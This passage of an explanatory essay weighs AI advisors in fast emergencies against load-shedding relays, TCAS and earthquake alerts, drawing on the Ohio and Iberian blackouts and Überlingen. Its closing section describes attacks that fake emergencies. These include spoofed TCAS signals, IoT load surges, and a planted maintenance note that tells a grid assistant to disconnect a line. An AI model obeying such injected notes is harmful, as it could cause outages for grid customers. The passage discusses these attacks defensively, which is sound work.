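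| Frequency | Time to cut customers off | Share of the utility's load |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 59.5 Hz | 0.3 seconds | About 7% |
| Falls to 59.3 Hz | 0.3 seconds | Another 7% |
| Falls to 59.1 Hz | 0.3 seconds | Another 7% |
| Falls to 58.9 Hz | 0.3 seconds | Another 7% |
| Stays below 59.5 Hz | 10 seconds | Another 2 to 3% |

At each of the first four stages, a relay detects that the frequency has crossed the threshold, waits at least a tenth of a second and opens a breaker. If the frequency keeps falling, the next stage begins. The last stage begins if the frequency has stopped falling but hasn't recovered. The aim is to prevent the frequency from staying below 59.5 Hz for more than 30 seconds.

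The standard calls for testing the relays with a frequency that falls by 0.2 Hz a second. At that rate, the frequency would take three seconds to fall from the first threshold to the fourth. A language model running at the speed Wen and colleagues measured could produce about 64 tokens in those three seconds, but nobody would have time to read them.

Operators act over minutes. They can switch lines, change the output of power stations, ask neighbouring grids for help or order load shedding themselves. An AI advisor could help with these decisions, and with preparations in the hours before an emergency.

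### Ohio, 2003: an hour without alarms

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It started in northern Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy had more than an hour to prevent it but didn't know they needed to.

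| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and the operators don't notice |
| 2:32 p.m. | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's screens show no sign of it |
| 3:05 p.m. | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 and 3:41 p.m. | Two more major lines disconnect |
| 3:42 p.m. | An operator realises that callers are reporting failures the computers haven't shown |
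| 4:06 p.m. | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread beyond the area |
| 4:10 to 4:13 p.m. | Most of the blackout happens |

Investigators concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. If the cut was certain to work and every megawatt mattered equally, it would have been worthwhile under the cost-loss rule once the chance of a wider blackout passed 2.4%. If it had only an even chance of working, the threshold would have been about 4.9%. Anyone who knew that three major lines were out on a hot afternoon would probably have estimated a higher chance than that.

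Automatic relays didn't shed this load because they respond to low frequency, and the frequency stayed close to normal until the final minutes. The early trouble was overloaded lines and low voltage in one area, which these relays aren't designed to detect. NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts of load in the area within ten minutes of an order.

An AI advisor could have helped in Ohio by noticing that the phone calls contradicted the screens. At 2:32 it might have said, "The caller reports a line trip that we have no alarm for. Check whether the alarms are working." A much simpler program could have sent the alarm software a test signal every minute and sounded a buzzer when no reply came. Either would have needed information from outside the failed alarm system. An advisor that relied on those alarms could have given false reassurance, as the weather assistant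 did when it couldn't see official alerts.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming trees, and rejected the alarm processor's failure as an explanation. So an advisor might have contained the blackout that afternoon, but FirstEnergy could also have prevented it with better maintenance.

### Spain, 2025: the wrong kind of failure

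The Spanish grid collapsed because its voltage was too high. Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long power line carrying little current produces more reactive power than it absorbs, as Janusz Bialek, an engineer at Imperial College London, explains in *Iberian blackout* (2026).

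At 12:03 p.m. on 28 April 2025, power flows and voltages on Spain's transmission grid began to swing up and down. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs the grid, followed an agreed protocol by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. Those steps calmed the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The swings had also pushed the voltage down at times, so the operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. When a second set of swings began at 12:19, the operators took more of the same measures.

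The voltage was rising by 12:22. The operators began reconnecting reactors and asked for another power station to help control the voltage, but the one they chose needed an hour and a half to start, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). About 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and didn't have time to connect the rest.

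At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and other plants disconnected. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 more over the next two seconds. Some of these plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

The frequency then fell, and automatic load shedding began. It worked as designed, but cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further. The grid collapsed at 12:33:24. Load shedding is a well-tested remedy for a shortage of generation, but in Spain high voltage had caused the shortage.

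An advisor could not have helped in the last 27 seconds, but it might have helped earlier. Between 11:04 and 11:09, the voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts in some places, and two transformers that supplied the railway disconnected. In its report, Red Eléctrica describes this as a possible prelude to what came later. But even if an advisor had recognised the pattern at 11:09 and called for the same power station, the station couldn't have been ready until 12:39, which was too late.

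Advice about the reactors had a better chance of helping. At 12:22 an advisor could have pointed out that nearly every measure against the swings had raised the voltage, and listed the reactors to reconnect first. Reconnecting them would have carried a risk, because the voltage might have dropped too low if the swings had returned. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, which doesn't require a language model.

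Accounts differ on whether anyone should have seen the danger. Red Eléctrica says no one could have predicted at noon what followed, and puts much of the blame on power stations that failed to absorb enough reactive power. Bialek says the rise in voltage was not unexpected. He also reports that Spain's regulator opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026, so Red Eléctrica has an interest in the answer. The ENTSO-E panel, led by experts from two unaffected grids, is therefore a better guide. It found no single cause and did not assign liability.

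Some grid failures leave slightly more time. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) describes one in which about eight minutes passed between the first line failure and the loss of about 28% of consumption. An operator could use one clear instruction in that time, but probably not a ranked list of options.

### A collision warning and a contrary order

The traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, gives pilots instructions when there is no time for discussion. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a first warning 48 seconds before that moment and an instruction 35 seconds before it, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".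 The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves and are supposed to do so without asking a controller.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the on-screen conflict warning and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

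At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend. The Tupolev's copilot objected, "It says 'climb'", but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order, then said the other plane was on the Tupolev's right when it was approaching from the left. Both planes kept descending and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board died.

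The Tupolev's crew had followed their manual, which ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. In its guide, the manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to obey TCAS when the two conflicted. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. The pilots of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken order to descend while their TCAS instructed them to climb. The other plane was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. Nine people suffered serious injuries when the 747 dived to avoid it. In November 2003 the UN's aviation agency gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

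At Überlingen, the planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, or if both had obeyed only the controller, since the DHL plane would then have stayed level. The danger arose because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. Favouring TCAS still makes sense because it issues an instruction only when the controller's separation of the planes appears to have failed.

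Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee a fast response. TCAS's designers assumed that pilots would reach the required rate of climb or descent within five seconds. The DHL crew obeyed the instruction and switched off the autopilot after about two seconds, but the plane took another 12 seconds to reach that rate. An AI advisor's designers could make the same mistake if they timed people's responses in a quiet office.

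### Seconds before the shaking

Earthquake early warning systems have even less time. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, followed by slower waves that do most of the damage. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, then software estimates the earthquake's size and location and sends an alert ahead of the slower waves.

Suppose an alert reaches phones ten seconds after an earthquake begins, and the damaging waves travel 3.5 kilometres a second. People within 35 kilometres get no warning, while those 100 kilometres away get about 19 seconds. If the software spent five more seconds checking its estimate, people between 35 and 52.5 kilometres away would also get no warning, and the area without one would more than double.

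ShakeAlert, the public earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, uses fixed thresholds. It sends emergency alerts to phones when it estimates a magnitude of at least 5.0, but only in areas where it predicts at least light shaking. Phone apps that use its data send alerts from magnitude 4.5. Lower thresholds cause more needless alerts but give people more time to act. Sarah Minson and colleagues showed in 2018 that people who wait for a forecast of strong shaking will often get it too late, because a large earthquake takes time to grow and nobody can tell at the start how large it will become.

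Earthquake warning systems sometimes send false alarms and sometimes fail to warn people of real earthquakes. In January 2018 Japan's system mistook two small earthquakes far apart for one large one and sent a needless warning. In December 2025 ShakeAlert warned people about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that hadn't happened. During Japan's great earthquake of 2011, the first estimates were too low, and the public in the Tokyo region got no early warning.

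Google runs a system that detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in Android phones. Richard Allen and colleagues reported in 2025 that 85% of the people who gave feedback on an alert had felt shaking, but only 36% had received the alert before the shaking started. Of 1,279 events that led to alerts, three were false alarms. Thunderstorms caused two, and a notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. That count doesn't include missed warnings. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake hit Turkey in 2023, the system badly underestimated it and sent only 469 alerts of the most urgent kind, though about ten million people were close enough to need one.

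People tolerate these mistakes partly because the usual response is to get under a table, which does little harm if nothing happens. Some railways also slow their trains automatically.

### What lets people trust a machine with speed

People have similar reasons to trust each of these systems to act quickly. Each can do only a few things, responds to a trigger that engineers can test, and has a record of its mistakes. People also know what to do when they disagree with it, in some cases because they learned from disasters. A general language model starts with almost none of these advantages.

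| | Load shedding | Collision avoidance | Earthquake alerts | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Cut off a set share of customers | Climb or descend | Warn people or slow trains | Almost any advice |
| Trigger | Measured frequency | Time until closest approach | Estimated size and shaking | Any text or image |
| Record of errors | Tests and reviews of past events | Decades of flights | Counts of false and missed alerts | Varies with the wording and the task |
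| When a person disagrees | Acts before anyone can object | Pilots follow the machine | People decide for themselves | No common rule |

Developers can narrow what the model can do by building software around it that accepts only, say, three commands. An organisation can also write a rule for handling disagreements and train everyone to follow it, but neither step makes the model's judgement more reliable.

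The trigger is harder to test. An engineer can feed a relay a falling frequency and time how long the breaker takes to open, but nobody can list every message, sensor reading and phone call that a language model might receive. Even changing the wording or answer format can alter the model's advice, as in the medical tests described earlier.

Measuring a low error rate also takes many tests. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases. To be as confident that it errs less than once in a million, they would need about three million tests without a mistake. That standard is reasonable for a system that checks a grid every second, since one false trigger per million checks would mean one about every 12 days. The tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare, and the developers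 would have to repeat them whenever they changed the model.

Even simple devices need continued testing after installation. Utilities in the northeast must report every year how much demand each stage of load shedding would have cut, and planners must reassess the whole scheme at least every five years. The FAA describes two revisions of TCAS made after pilots began using it, one to reduce needless alerts at low altitude and another to reduce the number of instructions it gave pilots.

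Spain's blackout is the best argument against relying only on fixed rules. Load shedding was a narrow action with a tested trigger, yet it worsened the collapse because nobody had designed it for this kind of failure. A model that could analyse the whole grid might have detected that cutting off customers was raising the voltage. But the blackout came only about five seconds after load shedding began, so the model would have needed permission to override a safety system almost instantly, in a situation nobody had tested.

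The same model could be more useful months before a failure. It could search simulated failures for cases where a protective rule makes things worse, then propose a better rule for engineers to test and install. Pan and colleagues' slow model did something similar when it wrote instructions for a faster one between games. This work could start with fast changes in voltage, which the ENTSO-E panel has recommended that Europe's defence plans be updated to cover.

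### AI in grid control rooms

AI assistants for grid operators mostly search, summarise and recommend. In July 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI product that reads reports about out-of-service equipment. Engineers had been scanning those reports by hand and then calculating how each outage would affect the grid. Reading reports is a sensible first use, because an engineer can catch a mistake before it affects anyone. The vendor has suggested that such software could eventually make some decisions itself.

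TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has used a tool called GridOptions to plan for the following day. The tool proposes ways of switching lines to relieve expected overloads, and planners have hours to choose among them.

Language models are less proven in live operations. In 2024 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed eGridGPT, a system that would test a model's suggestions on a simulated copy of the grid before an operator acted on them. This would catch some errors, but the simulation would have to finish in time and include the kind of failure under way. GridMind, which researchers at Argonne National Laboratory described in 2025, lets engineers ask for calculations in ordinary language and passes the arithmetic to conventional software. It gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model the researchers tried, but the tests didn't include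 control-room conditions such as missing data, constant phone calls and rising voltage.

Other AI systems do act, but in simulations. The French grid operator, RTE, has organised competitions in which software runs a simulated grid by switching lines and adjusting power stations. In one version, which Antoine Marot and colleagues described in 2022, the software also had to warn a human operator ahead of time when it wasn't confident of its next action. Each warning used up some of the operator's limited attention. This tests caution better than allowing unlimited warnings, because software that constantly asked for help would have no attention left to draw on when it really needed it.

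AI4REALNET, a European research project running from 2023 to 2027, is studying AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, with human operators in control or supervising. Its researchers, or others, could replay the Ohio afternoon with real operators, including the failed alarms and confusing phone calls, and measure how soon each team orders load shedding with and without an AI advisor. They should also include ordinary hot afternoons, to count how often the advisor persuades operators to cut off customers unnecessarily.

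### Faking an emergency

An attacker who can fake an emergency can use a fast automatic response to cause harm. Some false triggers happen without an attacker. When a substation serving many electric motors loses its supply, the motors keep turning for a moment and generate a weak current as they slow down. This can trip a frequency relay as if the grid were failing. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring a minimum voltage before the relay trips. NERC warns that if they set the minimum too high, the relay could fail to trip in a real emergency.

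Attackers can look for the same gaps. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory about TCAS (CISA, 2025). According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, an attacker with special radio equipment could in theory make nonexistent planes appear on a pilot's display or disable TCAS's instructions.

On March 1, 2025, pilots near Reagan National Airport in Washington took evasive action against planes that weren't there. Senator Ted Cruz blamed a test of anti-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy, according to Fortune (2025). Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing anything that day. False alerts like these could do lasting harm if pilots began to check whether a warning was real before obeying it. The rule made after Überlingen was meant to prevent that kind of hesitation.

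A false alarm can also delay the response to real emergencies. In April 2017, someone used a radio signal to set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens late at night. Thousands of worried people called 911, and callers waited up to six minutes for an answer.

An attacker may be able to create a real emergency instead. In 2018 Saleh Soltan and colleagues showed in simulations that someone who controlled enough internet-connected heaters and air conditioners could lower the grid's frequency by switching them all on at once. Bing Huang and colleagues replied in 2019 that existing protections, including load shedding, would usually prevent a complete blackout, though some customers would still lose power. Load shedding would then help the defenders, even though the attacker chose when it started.

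The damage a faked frequency reading can do depends on where the decision to shed load is made. Suppose 200 substations of equal size each measure the frequency separately, and together they can shed 7% of a utility's load. An attacker who fakes the reading at one substation cuts off 0.035% of the load. If a central AI system made the decision for all 200 from a single data feed, faking that feed could cut off the whole 7%. A central system does have the advantage that it can compare readings and detect when one substation's differs from the other 199. It could then alert an operator and leave the relays to act on their own measurements.

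Language models are an easier target because an attacker can try to influence them with words. A false maintenance note could tell the assistant to disconnect a line, or just describe a convincing emergency. If the assistant can only summarise notes, the damage is probably limited to wasted time and a misled engineer, but if it can also operate switches, the note could cause an outage. A utility can reduce that risk by letting only independent sensors trigger automatic switching, as with the chemical plant's siren, and by capping how much the software can disconnect.
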